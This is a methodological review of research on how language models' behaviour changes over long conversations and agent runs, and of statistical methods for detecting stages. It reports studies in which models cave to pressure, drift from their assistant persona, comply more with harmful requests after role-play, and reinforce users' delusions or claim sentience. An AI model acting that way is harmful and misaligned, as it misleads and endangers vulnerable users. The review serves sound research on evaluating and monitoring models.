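Song and Cai have some evidence from within runs. An agent wrote down its picture of the puzzle after each step, and they compared it with the puzzle's actual state. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the main puzzle, the picture became unreliable before the first invalid action in 78% of the failed runs they analysed, and at the same step in the other 22%. On average, the picture was 84% accurate three steps before that action, then 68%, 51%, and 39% at the action itself. The average could fall about this gradually even if accuracy in each run dropped from 90% to 30% in a single step, provided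 the drop came earlier in some runs than in others. The individual runs would show whether the loss was gradual or sudden.

### How well the geometric law holds

The best-fitting of three curves can still fit poorly, and Mittal's law is a poor fit for the chain task. If the error rate is constant, doubling the length squares the chance of success.

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links | Predicted for 16 from 8 |
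|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts per cell, so small departures from the law mean little. Qwen's fall from 87% to 13% is too large to attribute to the small sample. It looks more like a limit on length, or a hazard that rises along the chain. The result Mittal considers most important for people who run agents is therefore among those that fit the law worst.

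Mittal also argues that the hazard rises within runs, because the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. A constant hazard would also produce a fall if errors are permanent. If each step has a 3% chance of an error that spoils every later step, 85% of steps are correct in the first ten steps of a 30-step run and 46% in the last ten. Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered from an error, so this explanation fits the data. Measuring the hazard would require counting only the steps of runs that had made no error yet.

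The projections to longer tasks have a different problem, which is that they don't match the average success rate of 0.61 per step. Mittal projects from this rate that 42% of runs would succeed at 8 steps and 24% at 100. If each step succeeded independently with probability 0.61, only 2% of runs would succeed at 8 steps and practically none at 100. Perhaps the projection averages the separate curves of many models and tasks, about a quarter of which hardly ever fail. Such an average would not be geometric, as with the mixed tasks in Zhao's proof about hazards.

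In one of Mittal's comparisons, the model received all the operations in a single message instead of one per turn. Success still declined with length at about the same rate, though it started lower. The decline therefore seems to come from the number of dependent operations, with the turns themselves adding little. Shortening the context made the decline steeper. Mittal takes this as evidence against context length as the cause, but shortening the context also removed some of the agent's own earlier work, which it may have needed.

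Neither study settles how dangerous late steps are. But both suggest that failed runs often have distinct stages before and after the agent loses track of the facts, since it rarely recovers.

### Breaking points in HORIZON

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, looked for breaking points in more realistic work. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They collected more than 3,100 runs, mainly from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. They define a breaking point as a region of the curve where success collapses and mistakes change from recoverable to irreversible, and they report a sharp drop in all four domains.

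They publish exact figures for the robot arms:

| Length of task | GPT-5 variants | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 93% | 96% |
| Second | 41% | 26% |
| Third | 26% | 11% |
| Longest | 7% | 4% |

There is no plateau before the fall. The largest drop comes at the first extension. If the number of steps had doubled and the error rate per step had stayed the same, the success rates would have fallen only to 86% and 93%. Either the individual steps were also harder in the longer tasks, or the number of steps much more than doubled. We can't tell which from the horizontal axis, because it shows the number of subtasks, and a subtask can require several actions.

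For websites and operating systems, Wang and colleagues started from tasks on which GPT-5-mini had a perfect score in a baseline run. This sensibly ensures that the tasks are possible, but it also means that the curve starts near the top by design and can only fall. GPT-5-mini will have succeeded on some of these tasks partly by luck. The success rate also has to fall when a longer task consists of several independent ones. If five tasks each succeed 80% of the time, all five succeed only 33% of the time.

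A breaking point on such a curve is also weak evidence of when a run breaks. If three-part tasks usually fail, the agents may be failing in the first part. In one of the published website runs, the agent had the long task of answering three questions about a shop. The failure began with its first action, when it opened an address that didn't work, and it then tried the same address twice more.

### Does accumulated drift protect a conversation?

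*Time-To-Inconsistency* used survival analysis to study a different kind of failure, the first wrong answer under pressure. Its 36,951 turns come from conversations in which a model answered a question correctly and was then challenged, for example with "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. The analysis treats conversations with no wrong answer by turn 8 as censored, which means it counts them as lasting at least that long without assuming when they would have failed.

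The study measured how much the user's messages changed, using embeddings:

shift at turn t = 1 − cosine similarity between the user's messages at turns t − 1 and t

accumulated drift at turn t = sum of all shifts up to turn t

A large shift was associated with a much higher hazard of failure, about 4.7 times higher for GPT-4o in one statistical model. But in another statistical model, accumulated drift was associated with a time to failure 1.4 to 2.6 times as long. The study concludes that accumulated drift is "genuinely protective" and that AI models adapt to a changing conversation.

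A simpler explanation is that fragile conversations fail early and leave the sample. Suppose half of all conversations are fragile and fail at 60% of large shifts and 20% of small ones. The other half are sturdy and fail 5% of the time either way. No conversation ever adapts. After three turns, the survivors look like this:

| First three shifts | Fragile share of survivors | Chance of failure at a large fourth shift |
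|---|---|---|
| All small | 37% | 26% |
| All large | 7% | 9% |

Conversations with more accumulated drift are now about a third as likely to fail as those with less, because the large shifts have already removed nearly all the fragile ones. The example reproduces both findings, that each large shift does harm and that accumulated drift appears to help, even though drift doesn't protect any conversation in it.

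The study adjusted for the model, the subject and the difficulty level of the question, but not for the model's confidence in its particular answer, which is an obvious reason some conversations would be sturdier than others. It argues that the benefit is not a statistical artifact because two kinds of survival model agree on it. But both survival models used the same surviving conversations, so their agreement can't rule out selection.

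One of the two may have a further bias, because it describes each conversation by summary figures that include accumulated drift. If drift is summed only up to the failure, a conversation that fails at turn 2 includes one shift, while one that lasts eight turns includes seven. Long survival would then cause high accumulated drift, and the two would be associated even if all conversations were equally robust.

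The word "drift" is also misleading, because the topic did not gradually evolve. The challenges came from eight fixed templates, two of which proposed a wrong answer, so a large shift mostly means that the user moved from one template to a very different one. The analysis included the length of each message but not its type, so some of the harm attributed to abrupt shifts may come from the templates that are hardest to resist.

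At one point the study reports the reverse of its main finding: conversations in the top quarter for accumulated drift lasted a median of 4.2 turns, compared with more than 7.8 for low-risk ones. The same two numbers appear in a table that groups conversations by predicted risk, so this may be a wording error.

A warning system based on the survival model still worked fairly well. On 140 held-out test conversations, it gave a warning before the first wrong answer in 76% of those that failed and a false alarm in 19% of those that did not. A sign of fragility can help predict failure whether or not it affects the model.

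An experimenter could test whether accumulated drift protects the model by taking conversations that survived several large shifts and rewriting the earlier challenges to resemble each other, while leaving the model's correct answers in place. Both versions of each conversation would then receive the same next challenge. Because they share a question and a set of answers, neither is more fragile to begin with. If accumulated drift is protective, the model should give in more often in the rewritten version.

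## Could the stages come from the user, the task or the annotator?

A sharp change can appear in single runs, at the same turn and on a continuous score, without being a change in the model. Suppose a user spends ten turns on a spreadsheet and then asks the model whether it ever gets lonely. The tone of the replies will change at once, and measures of the text will show it, but a model that ignored everything except the latest message would produce the same break. The software around the model or a sudden increase in the task's difficulty can also cause a break. An annotator may also see a boundary where nothing in particular happened.

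### Users who change the subject

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far models move away from their usual assistant persona during a conversation. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play a range of characters, such as a jester or a ghost, and recorded the models' internal activations. For each model, they subtracted the average activation for the characters from the average for its normal behaviour to get a direction. A reply's position along this direction shows how close the model is to its usual persona.

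Three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) then played the users. Each pair held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. In coding and writing, the tested models stayed within the range of their usual persona. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved well away from it. This pattern held for all three tested models and all three simulated users. Since the effect depended on the domain, length alone can't be the cause. However, the curves are averages, so they don't show whether individual conversations changed gradually or suddenly.

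Lu and colleagues also converted each user message into an embedding and used it to predict the position of the model's next reply. The embedding explained 53–77% of the variation in that position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest user message and less on the model's previous position.

These two figures could also arise if the model's position simply carries over from turn to turn and the simulated user picks up the model's tone. A user talking to a mystical-sounding model will write mystical-sounding messages. Those messages would predict the model's next position well, because they reflect its previous one, but they would hardly predict the next change. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the user's message depends on the conversation so far. A regression that included both the latest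 message and the model's previous position would come closer to separating their effects.

In another of their experiments, the model answered a harmless question while playing one of 275 roles, then received a harmful request from the same set of 440, whatever the role. The further its first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often it answered the request harmfully (r = 0.39 to 0.52). Earlier turns therefore matter even when the latest message doesn't vary, although the instruction to play the role was still in the context.

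A user's questions can move a model away from the assistant persona and back again. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. Its replies began far from the assistant persona, moved further away when the user asked about the character's background, and returned when the user asked for ordinary explanations. Lu and colleagues interpret the return as a sign of an attractor. But the user's questions caused the return, and a model should return to an attractor without such prompting.

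### Requests that build up over several turns

Users also keep adding to their requests. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, analysed the user messages in 8,133 conversations, 670 from a commercial collection and the rest from the public PRISM dataset. Tannenbaum used word rules to detect nine kinds of element in a request, such as a budget, a location or a correction. About one in five follow-up messages added a kind of element that the user had not mentioned before.

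In commercial conversations with at least five user messages, the share in which every kind had already appeared rose from 15.7% after the first message to 71.1% after the fifth. In PRISM it rose from 12.2% to 83.5%. The build-up that Tannenbaum describes as gradual is gradual only on average, because in any one conversation a budget is absent until the user mentions it. If a model recommends expensive laptops at turns 2, 4 and 6 and only cheap ones from turn 8, this may be because the user named a price limit at turn 7.

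In about half of the commercial conversations and 45% of those in PRISM, the last user message left out at least one kind of element from earlier messages, so an analyst who looks only at the latest message can miss a constraint that the reply follows. Some of the users' new constraints may also have been reactions to what the model had just suggested, but Tannenbaum did not analyse the models' replies.

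A short message can look like a change of topic. The last message contained a median of only 36% of the distinct content words the user used in the whole conversation. But a random sample of the user's words of the same length would contain about 35%.

### A boundary known in advance

Compaction, in which software replaces old messages with a summary, creates a boundary at a recorded point in a coding agent's session. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction changes how the model presents itself. They collected 57 long sessions of people working with the agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, which included 169 compactions.

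Ding and colleagues copied the context at chosen points, asked a model a question on the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the questions couldn't affect the session. One of the five questions was which programming language the model liked best and why. A judge model that wasn't told the position or the condition scored each answer from 0 (an unhedged personal opinion) to 3 (the usual reply that an assistant has no preferences). They define drift as the score after meaningless filler text of the same length minus the score after the real session.

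For Claude Sonnet 5, the model the researchers tested on all the sessions, drift averaged 0.165 points. From just before a compaction to just after it, drift changed by an average of −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.074 to +0.019). The whole interval lies within ±0.08, the range of change they treat as negligible. They say they fixed this margin beforehand, but they did not separately register their analysis of compactions in the session they studied most closely.

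This is an equivalence test, and it is more informative than a failure to find a difference. An ordinary test starts by assuming that nothing changed, so a small or noisy study will often find no change even if there was one. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the change is at least as large as the margin m. It rejects this assumption only if

−m < lower end of the interval, and upper end of the interval < m

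Noise widens the interval, which makes it harder to conclude that nothing important changed.

Knowing where to look also reduces the risk of false alarms. A 40-turn run has 39 possible boundaries. If testing each one had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 86% of runs without any change would produce at least one. Ding and colleagues had only one place to test per compaction, and they did not choose it by looking at the scores. The equivalence test also limits how large a missed break could be, whereas a search that finds nothing does not.

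That limit of 0.08 is small on a three-point scale, but it is about half the average drift. The result rules out that a compaction typically removes all of the drift, but not that it removes 40% of it. The average could also be near zero because increases after some compactions cancelled out decreases after others. Ding and colleagues saw no jump at a compaction in any single session, but with only 15 answers per condition at each point, they could have detected only large jumps. In the main analysis, the model also read a fixed-length window of each session, and that window may have changed less at a compaction than the agent's full context did.

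In another control, they shuffled the real session or replaced it with an unrelated one, and the drift was almost the same (differences of 0.018 and 0.013 points). If the drift were a late stage in a sequence, it should depend on what came earlier and in what order. Here it seems to depend only on having some real work in the context. It was also present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards.

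Drift still depended on the model. When Ding and colleagues measured the start of one session more closely, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed drift after a single agent step, Sonnet 4.6 by step 25, and Opus 4.1 not at all within 1,500 steps. All three read the same transcript, so the text alone can't explain the difference. But estimating when drift begins requires many answers. In a pilot with five answers per measurement point, Haiku 4.5 also seemed to drift from the first step, by 0.60 points. With 25 answers, the estimate was 0.24, which was indistinguishable from zero.

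### When the work gets harder

Tasks have phases of their own. A programmer reads code before changing it and runs the tests afterwards, and a sensible agent will do the same in every run. Difficulty can also change along the way. Suppose an agent completes 95% of easy subtasks and 60% of hard ones, wherever they come in the run. If a benchmark puts twenty easy subtasks before twenty hard ones, its success rate will drop by 35 percentage points at subtask 21.

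The experimenter can check for this by shuffling the subtasks separately for each run. If the drop stays at position 21, it depends on how long the agent has been working. If success is the same at every position, the original drop came from the order of the subtasks. When later steps build on earlier ones, shuffling isn't possible, so the experimenter has to match the difficulty of the steps instead, as researchers have done in 100-turn dialogues.

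### Order and timing in the delusional-spiral logs

Researchers use the term "delusional spiral" for long conversations in which a user and a chatbot reinforce false beliefs. There is limited evidence about the order of events in these conversations, although the term suggests a typical course. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages in the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. A model annotator, Gemini 3 Flash, checked the messages for 28 codes, such as a chatbot's claim to be sentient. It read each message with the three before it and scored how well a code fitted, from 0 to 10.

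Moore and colleagues report that in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages.

The annotation method may have produced part of the first pattern. The annotator could see the declaration of love when it judged each of the three messages that followed, and a merely friendly reply may look romantic in that context. The comparison also doesn't establish an order, because some conversations are more romantic than others. Computing the same ratio for the three messages before the declaration would help. The second pattern is ambiguous too. If long conversations are more romantic throughout, a romantic message will tend to have many messages after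 it even if it doesn't prolong the conversation. Moore and colleagues accept that such topics could be a cause or a result of heavy use.

Using different cut-offs for different codes can create a false order. Moore and colleagues counted most codes as present from a score of 7, but required a 9 for codes about harm and a few others. Suppose the scores for two behaviours both start at zero and rise by 0.25 per turn. If the cut-off is 7 for the first and 9 for the second, the first is coded as present from turn 28 and the second from turn 36. A reader of the codes would conclude that the first behaviour leads to the second, although their scores rose identically.

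Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion. That makes sense for describing harmful conversations, but it means the sample can't show how often an early phase leads to a later one. Even if flattery came before delusion in all 19 logs, it might have led to nothing worse in thousands of other conversations.

*DelusionEval*, a later study by Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), gives an idea of how strong this kind of selection can be. The researchers took short stretches of these logs that contained harmful behaviour and had models write new replies to the same user messages. Delusional behaviour appeared in 86% of the original replies and 50% of the new ones by GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals. The researchers expected a drop because they had selected the conversations for being harmful. For the same reason, a rerun of any transcript picked for its dramatic turn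 should tend to be less dramatic. The reruns also lacked any system prompts and memories from the original conversations, which may have contributed to the drop.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a smooth model to logs from the same project. In this model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the log-odds that later messages will do so, and the effect then fades at a constant rate. They estimated how many turns it takes for half the effect to disappear, counting only the turns of the party being influenced:

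| Influence | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.4 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 |
| User on chatbot | 0.5 |

This single rule can produce what look like stages. Using the average estimates and assuming the user has no influence, the chatbot endorses a delusion in about 7% of messages if it has not done so recently. After a long unbroken series of endorsements, the chance is roughly 80% or more. A log could therefore contain long stretches with and without endorsements even though the rule never changed.

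The study doesn't rule out real stages, because Mehta and colleagues compared their model only with a version in which the chatbot has no influence on the user. They also caution that a consistent order in time does not prove causation. Their annotator, like the one in the first study, read three earlier messages when labelling each one, which could make neighbouring labels more alike than the messages are.

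### Do annotators agree on where a phase begins?

In the first study of the logs, Moore and colleagues report a kappa of 0.613 among human raters (1 would be perfect agreement) and 0.566 between the model and the human majority. Agreement between the model and humans was only 0.08 for chatbots misrepresenting their abilities. Mehta and colleagues report agreement among humans on delusions of 0.60 for chatbot messages and 0.53 for user messages.

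All of these figures concern single messages. To support a claim about stages, annotators also need to agree on where a phase begins. Neither study measured this, and good agreement on messages doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a behaviour begins at turn 23, and an annotator has a 5% chance of wrongly coding each earlier turn as showing it. If the analyst takes the first coded turn as the beginning, it will be too early in 68% of runs. To measure agreement on boundaries, researchers could have several people mark the starting turn independently, then compare the typical distance between their marks with the distance between random marks.

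Model judges can differ even on the direction of a change. When Ding and colleagues used judges from five model families, average drift ranged from −0.116 to +0.166 depending on the judge. The compaction result comes from the judge at the top of that range. But some differences disappear with more data and a corrected setup. For Haiku 4.5, with five answers per condition, one judge's scores showed a drift of +0.80 and another's showed −0.20. With 125 answers per condition, and after a fix to a limit that had cut off some of the second judge's output, the drifts were +0.90 and +0.82.

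### Fixed scripts and decoy transcripts

An experimenter can hold the user constant by replaying the same messages. Lu and colleagues did this in several case studies while preventing the model's activations from moving too far from the assistant persona. The model wrote new replies throughout and no longer encouraged delusions or social isolation. The user's messages alone had therefore not determined how the original conversations went. Later user messages may no longer fit the new replies, although Lu and colleagues found that this did not seriously disrupt the conversations.

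*DelusionEval* avoids the mismatch by keeping the original replies in the context and asking for one new reply at a time, but this means the model can't shape the conversation over several turns. Given the same contexts, models showed delusional behaviour in 11% (GPT-5.4 mini) to 70% (a version of Grok 4.20) of replies, so this difference must come from the models. For GPT-5.4, adding 100 earlier messages from the same conversation raised the rate by about 4 percentage points, so the rate depended on more than the latest user message.

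Tannenbaum proposes keeping the last user message fixed and giving the model the full history, only the user's earlier messages, or no history. If a supposed late stage appears even without the model's earlier replies, the user's messages are enough to produce it. Branching a saved run allows more precise changes to the history.

Studies also need to control for annotators' expectations. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which a model played a student with ADHD. Four model judges rated each block of four turns separately, without seeing the rest of the conversation or the instructions for the character. This makes it less likely that a judge will report a decline just because a block comes late in the conversation. But a greeting can still reveal a block's position, and ratings of whole blocks can't show at which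 of the four turns a break occurred.

Annotators who have to mark boundaries need to read longer stretches. The researcher can hide the turn numbers, avoid naming the expected phases, and allow "no phases" as an answer. The researcher can also mix in decoys, such as conversations with their turns shuffled. If annotators still find the usual phases in the usual order, they are relying on their expectations. But shuffled conversations often read like nonsense, so annotators may recognise them. A more convincing decoy is a series of self-contained questions in random order. The model answers each one without seeing the others, so nothing can build up over the transcript. If annotators find phases in 60% of real transcripts and 50% of decoys, only the difference of 10 percentage points is evidence of phases in the real ones.

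## When does changepoint detection find breaks in smooth drift?

Annotators who expect phases tend to find them, and letting a program place the boundaries can also produce spurious stages. A changepoint is a position in a series where an analyst takes its statistical properties to change abruptly. Many algorithms search for changepoints, but most can only describe a run as a series of flat stretches. If the scores drift steadily, such an algorithm returns the flat stretches that fit the drift best, and these can look just like stages.

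### How a penalised search places its cuts

Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, describe the usual approach, which gives every possible division of a series a total cost:

total cost = sum of the costs of all segments + β × (number of segments)

The cost of a segment measures how badly a single level describes it. If the noise has a known variance σ², the cost is the sum of the squared distances from the segment's average, divided by σ². Without the penalty β, the search would put every turn in its own segment, because that makes the total cost zero. A common choice for β comes from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds ln n for each adjustable number in a series of n turns. A new segment adds two such numbers, its level and its starting point, so β = 2 ln n.

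For example, the scores 5, 6, 5, 6, 9, 8, 9, 8, with a noise variance of 1, have an average of 7 and a total squared error of 20 when treated as one segment. Cutting them in the middle gives two segments with averages of 5.5 and 8.5 and a squared error of 1 each. Adding a penalty of about 4.2 per segment brings the totals to about 24.2 without the cut and 10.3 with it. A further cut would reduce the error by less than 1 and add another penalty of about 4.2, so the best division has two segments.

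Binary segmentation is a greedy search. It finds the best single cut in the whole run, keeps it if it improves the fit by more than the penalty, and repeats this within each part until no cut passes. This is fast, but it can miss changes that pass only when cut together. For example, if a 40-turn run is flat except for turns 16 to 25, which are two standard deviations higher, the best single cut improves the fit by 6.0. That is less than the penalty of 7.4, so the search stops without finding either change, even though cutting at both would improve the fit by 30.

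An exact search considers every division. A 40-turn run has about 550 billion of them, but there is no need to list them. If F(s) is the lowest total cost for the first s turns, then

F(s) = the smallest value, over all t before s, of F(t) + cost(t+1 to s) + β

with F(0) = 0. This works because the best division up to turn s must consist of a last segment and the best division of everything before it. For 40 turns, the program has to compute only 820 segment costs.

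Killick and colleagues' algorithm, PELT, gets the same answer faster by discarding values of t that it no longer needs to check. If F(t) + cost(t+1 to s) is already at least F(s), then for any longer stretch of the series, a last segment that starts just after s will do at least as well as one that starts just after t, so the program can ignore t from then on. This matters for series with many thousands of points, but any computer can run the slower version on a conversation of 40 turns.

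### A staircase fitted to a ramp

An exact search finds the best staircase, even if the data are a ramp. The number of steps is easy to work out. Suppose a score rises in a straight line by R over n turns, and the analyst cuts the run into k equal segments. The score rises by R/k within each segment. Values spread evenly over an interval of width w have a variance of w²/12, so the squared error over the whole run is

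n × (R/k)² / 12 = nR² / (12k²)

On this scale the penalty is 2σ² ln n per segment, and the total is

nR² / (12k²) + 2kσ² ln n

More segments reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best compromise:

k = cube root of [ nR² / (12σ² ln n) ]

For a rise of three standard deviations (R = 3σ), this is 2.0 at 40 turns and 3.0 at 200 turns. The search reports two stages in the shorter run and three in the longer one, although neither run has any stages. If the longer run instead drifts at the same rate per turn as the shorter one, it rises by 15σ and the search reports nine stages, each about 22 turns long. An analyst might take such regular lengths as a sign of a natural rhythm.

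Longer runs don't solve the problem. Boysen, Kempe and colleagues (2009), in *Consistencies and rates of convergence of jump-penalized least squares estimators*, proved that if the true signal is a staircase, this kind of search eventually finds the right number of jumps as the data grow. If the signal changes smoothly, the fitted staircase also gets closer to the truth, but by adding steps. Their rate for the error, the cube root of (ln n)/n, matches the formula above.

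Raising the penalty is a poor remedy because the number of false stages is roughly inversely proportional to the penalty's cube root, so halving the number takes about eight times the penalty. For the 200-turn run with a rise of 3σ, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the standard value before the search returned only one segment. At that penalty, the search would also miss a real switch in the middle of the run unless the switch was larger than about 1.5σ, whereas with the standard penalty it can find one of about 0.5σ.

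### Letting a straight line compete

A better remedy is to include smooth change among the candidates. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its starting level and its slope, so it receives the same penalty as one segment. The table shows the total penalized error of four descriptions for three kinds of 40-turn run, each changing by about 3σ. It leaves out the noise, which adds roughly the same amount to every cell.

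| True shape of the run | One flat segment | Two | Three | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | 37 | 22 | 25 | 7 |
| Drift that closes a tenth of the gap each turn | 33 | 21 | 25 | 13 |
| Switch after turn 20 | 97 | 15 | 22 | 30 |

Among the flat descriptions, two segments score best in every row, so an analyst who considers only those will report two stages in all three runs. When the line is also a candidate, it scores best in both rows without a break, and the run with a real switch is still identified correctly. In the second row, the false boundary falls after turn 9, where the decline has slowed but not stopped. Drift may level off, as Dongre and colleagues argue, so a levelling curve should be a candidate too. With three adjustable numbers, it would score 11 in that row, slightly lower, and so better, than the line.

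Beaulieu and Killick (2018) made this comparison for temperature records in *Distinguishing Trends and Shifts from Memory in Climate Data*. They warn that a method that only detects shifts in the average will fit a trend as a "staircase". Their program fits eight models to each series. Four have a constant level or a straight trend, each with or without autocorrelation, and no changepoints. The other four add changepoints to these models, and the program places them using PELT.

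The result bears on the well-known argument about whether global warming paused in the late 1990s. Of the eight models, only the staircase model put a changepoint there, and it fitted so much worse than the best model that it had essentially no support. In four of the five temperature datasets, the best model had a single break, in 1962 or 1972, after which warming was faster. For the fifth, the best model had three breaks and assumed no autocorrelation, but its leftover errors were autocorrelated.

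### Alarms that run alongside a conversation

Penalised methods look back over a finished run, whereas an operator may want an alarm while the run is still going. The standard tool is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. To watch for a fall, the operator chooses a baseline and an allowance for ordinary variation, then updates a running total S at every turn:

S = the larger of 0 and (previous S + baseline − score − allowance)

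The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold. Small shortfalls disappear into the allowance, but persistent ones accumulate.

This example uses two runs from the table of six shapes, with a baseline of 90, an allowance of 5 and a threshold of 40. When the score switches from 90 to 20 at turn 23, S jumps to 65 and the alarm sounds at once. When the score drifts down by 2 points a turn, S stays at zero for three turns, then grows to 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 and 49, so the alarm sounds at turn 10, even though the score falls no faster there than at any other turn. Raising the threshold to 100 would delay the alarm for the drift by four turns, to turn 14, and the alarm for the switch by only one, to turn 24.

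An alarm is therefore good evidence that the scores have left the baseline, but not that they left it suddenly. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes such monitors for deployed models, with the threshold set to limit false alarms under normal conditions. Xie adds that the more relevant change may be in the distribution of the next score given the earlier ones. This is close to the definition of a regime, and steady drift would not count as a change under it. To detect this kind of change, the monitor would have to predict each score from the earlier ones and accumulate only the prediction errors.

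### Noise that wanders

Autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring values in a series to resemble each other, can produce false stages even when there is no drift. Conversations should have plenty of it, because a cheerful message becomes part of the context for the next one. The simplest model is

deviation from the average = φ × (previous deviation) + fresh noise

with φ between 0 and 1. Climate researchers call this red noise. At φ = 0.9, a series stays on one side of its average for about seven turns at a time, compared with two for independent noise, and some stretches are much longer. The average of a long stretch also varies more. At φ = 0.5 its variance is about three times what independent noise would give, and at φ = 0.8 about nine times. A method that assumes independence will mistake this wandering for a series of shifts.

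The surface temperature of the North Pacific has a leading pattern, the Pacific Decadal Oscillation, that seems to stay in one state for decades and then flip. Oceanographers argued for years over whether these flips were real changes of regime. Rudnick and Davis (2003), in *Red noise and regime shifts*, generated random series with the same mix of slow and fast fluctuations as the real record but with no regimes. A procedure others had used to identify regime shifts was likely to find them in these series too.

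This undermined the procedure but did not prove that the regimes were false. In *Comment on 'Regime shifts and red noise in the North Pacific'*, Rudnick and Davis (2006) pointed out that they had not concluded whether the regimes were real. They were replying to Overland, Percival and Mofjeld (2006), who distinguish two uses of the word "regime" in *Regime Shifts and Red Noise in the North Pacific*. One requires several stable states with rapid transitions between them. The other requires only that the average differs from one period of years to another, which red noise alone can produce. People who report stages in transcripts often claim the first kind of regime when they have evidence only for the second.

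Beaulieu and Killick later fitted their eight models to the Pacific record. The best was a constant level with autocorrelation (φ = 0.55) and no shifts. A trend with autocorrelation was almost as good, and every model with changepoints did much worse. They also tested an older method, which repeats a t-test along the series, on simulated series with no shifts. It found shifts in 34% of the series with independent noise and 96% of those with autocorrelated noise.

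Rodionov (2006), in *Use of prewhitening in climate regime shift detection*, removes autocorrelation before searching for shifts by estimating φ and subtracting the predictable part of each value. But a real shift also makes neighbouring values alike. In a 40-turn run with independent noise and a switch of 3σ in the middle, the usual estimate of φ is about 0.65, although the true value is zero. Subtracting the predictable part with that estimate would remove most of the switch. Estimating φ from the differences between nearby turns is safer, since only one or two of these contain the jump.

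The alternative is to model drift, jumps and autocorrelated noise together. Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, describe each score as an underlying level plus autocorrelated noise. The level can take small random steps at every turn, with a penalty that grows with their size, or jump any distance for a fixed penalty. Their program, DeCAFS, labels a movement a changepoint only when the fixed penalty is the smaller of the two. With a fixed penalty of 2 ln n and n = 40 turns, the movement must be more than about 2.7 times the typical small step.

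DeCAFS was tested on about 4,000 measurements from a probe lowered into a borehole, where the signal should jump as the probe passes from one layer of rock to another. A standard method reported far too many layers, and still reported too many after its penalty was raised to allow for autocorrelation. Judged by eye, the layers DeCAFS found were much more plausible. A conversation provides much less data. With 40 scores, an analyst can hardly estimate the size of the small steps, the autocorrelation and the noise separately, and the number of changepoints detected depends on all three. Estimating them from many runs of the same model would be more reliable.

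### Testing a break where the search found it

After finding a break, analysts often test whether the averages before and after it differ. An ordinary test is misleading here because they found the break by searching for the position where the difference was largest. This is one reason the repeated t-test produced false shifts in 34% of series with independent noise, although each test had a false-alarm rate of 5%. The problem does not arise when the boundary is known in advance, as with compaction.

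Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2019), in *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection*, correct for the search. They ask how often a difference this large would occur by chance among datasets in which the same algorithm would have reported a changepoint at the same place. The steps are:

1. Compute the difference between the average of the h turns before the break and the average of the h turns after it.
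2. Imagine making this difference larger or smaller while leaving everything else in the data alone, and find all the values at which the algorithm would still report the break.
3. Compare the observed difference only with the values found in step 2, weighted by how likely they are if there was no change.

Suppose h is 10, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the observed difference is 1.0. An ordinary test gives p = 0.025. But suppose the algorithm reports this break only when the difference is at least 0.8 in either direction, which happens by chance 7.4% of the time. The corrected p-value is then 0.025/0.074, or 0.34, which is no evidence of a break. If the observed difference were 2.0, the corrected p-value would be about 0.0001, which is still highly significant.

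Jewell and colleagues simulated series of 2,000 values with no changes and set the algorithms to report about 50 changepoints in each. Ordinary tests gave far too many small p-values, while the corrected tests gave the right number. The corrected tests also had reasonable power to detect real changes. Of the 38 changepoints the algorithm reported in a stretch of human DNA, an earlier correction confirmed 15 and the new ones confirmed 25 to 27.

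An easier option is to search for the break in the odd-numbered turns and test it in the even-numbered ones. This is valid if the noise is independent from turn to turn, but it was less able to detect real changes in Jewell and colleagues' simulations because each step uses only half the data. It isn't valid for most conversations, because neighboring turns resemble each other. Searching in some runs and testing in others avoids this problem, provided the break is expected at the same turn in every run.

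The corrected test also assumes independent noise, and it checks only whether the averages differ, which they do under steady drift. In the 40-turn run that rises by 3σ, the average of the second half is 1.5σ higher than that of the first, nearly five times the standard error. A valid test will therefore reject the hypothesis of no difference, even though the run has no break. Correcting for the search protects against mistaking noise for a change, but distinguishing a break from drift still requires a comparison with a smooth curve.

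### What can one run reveal?

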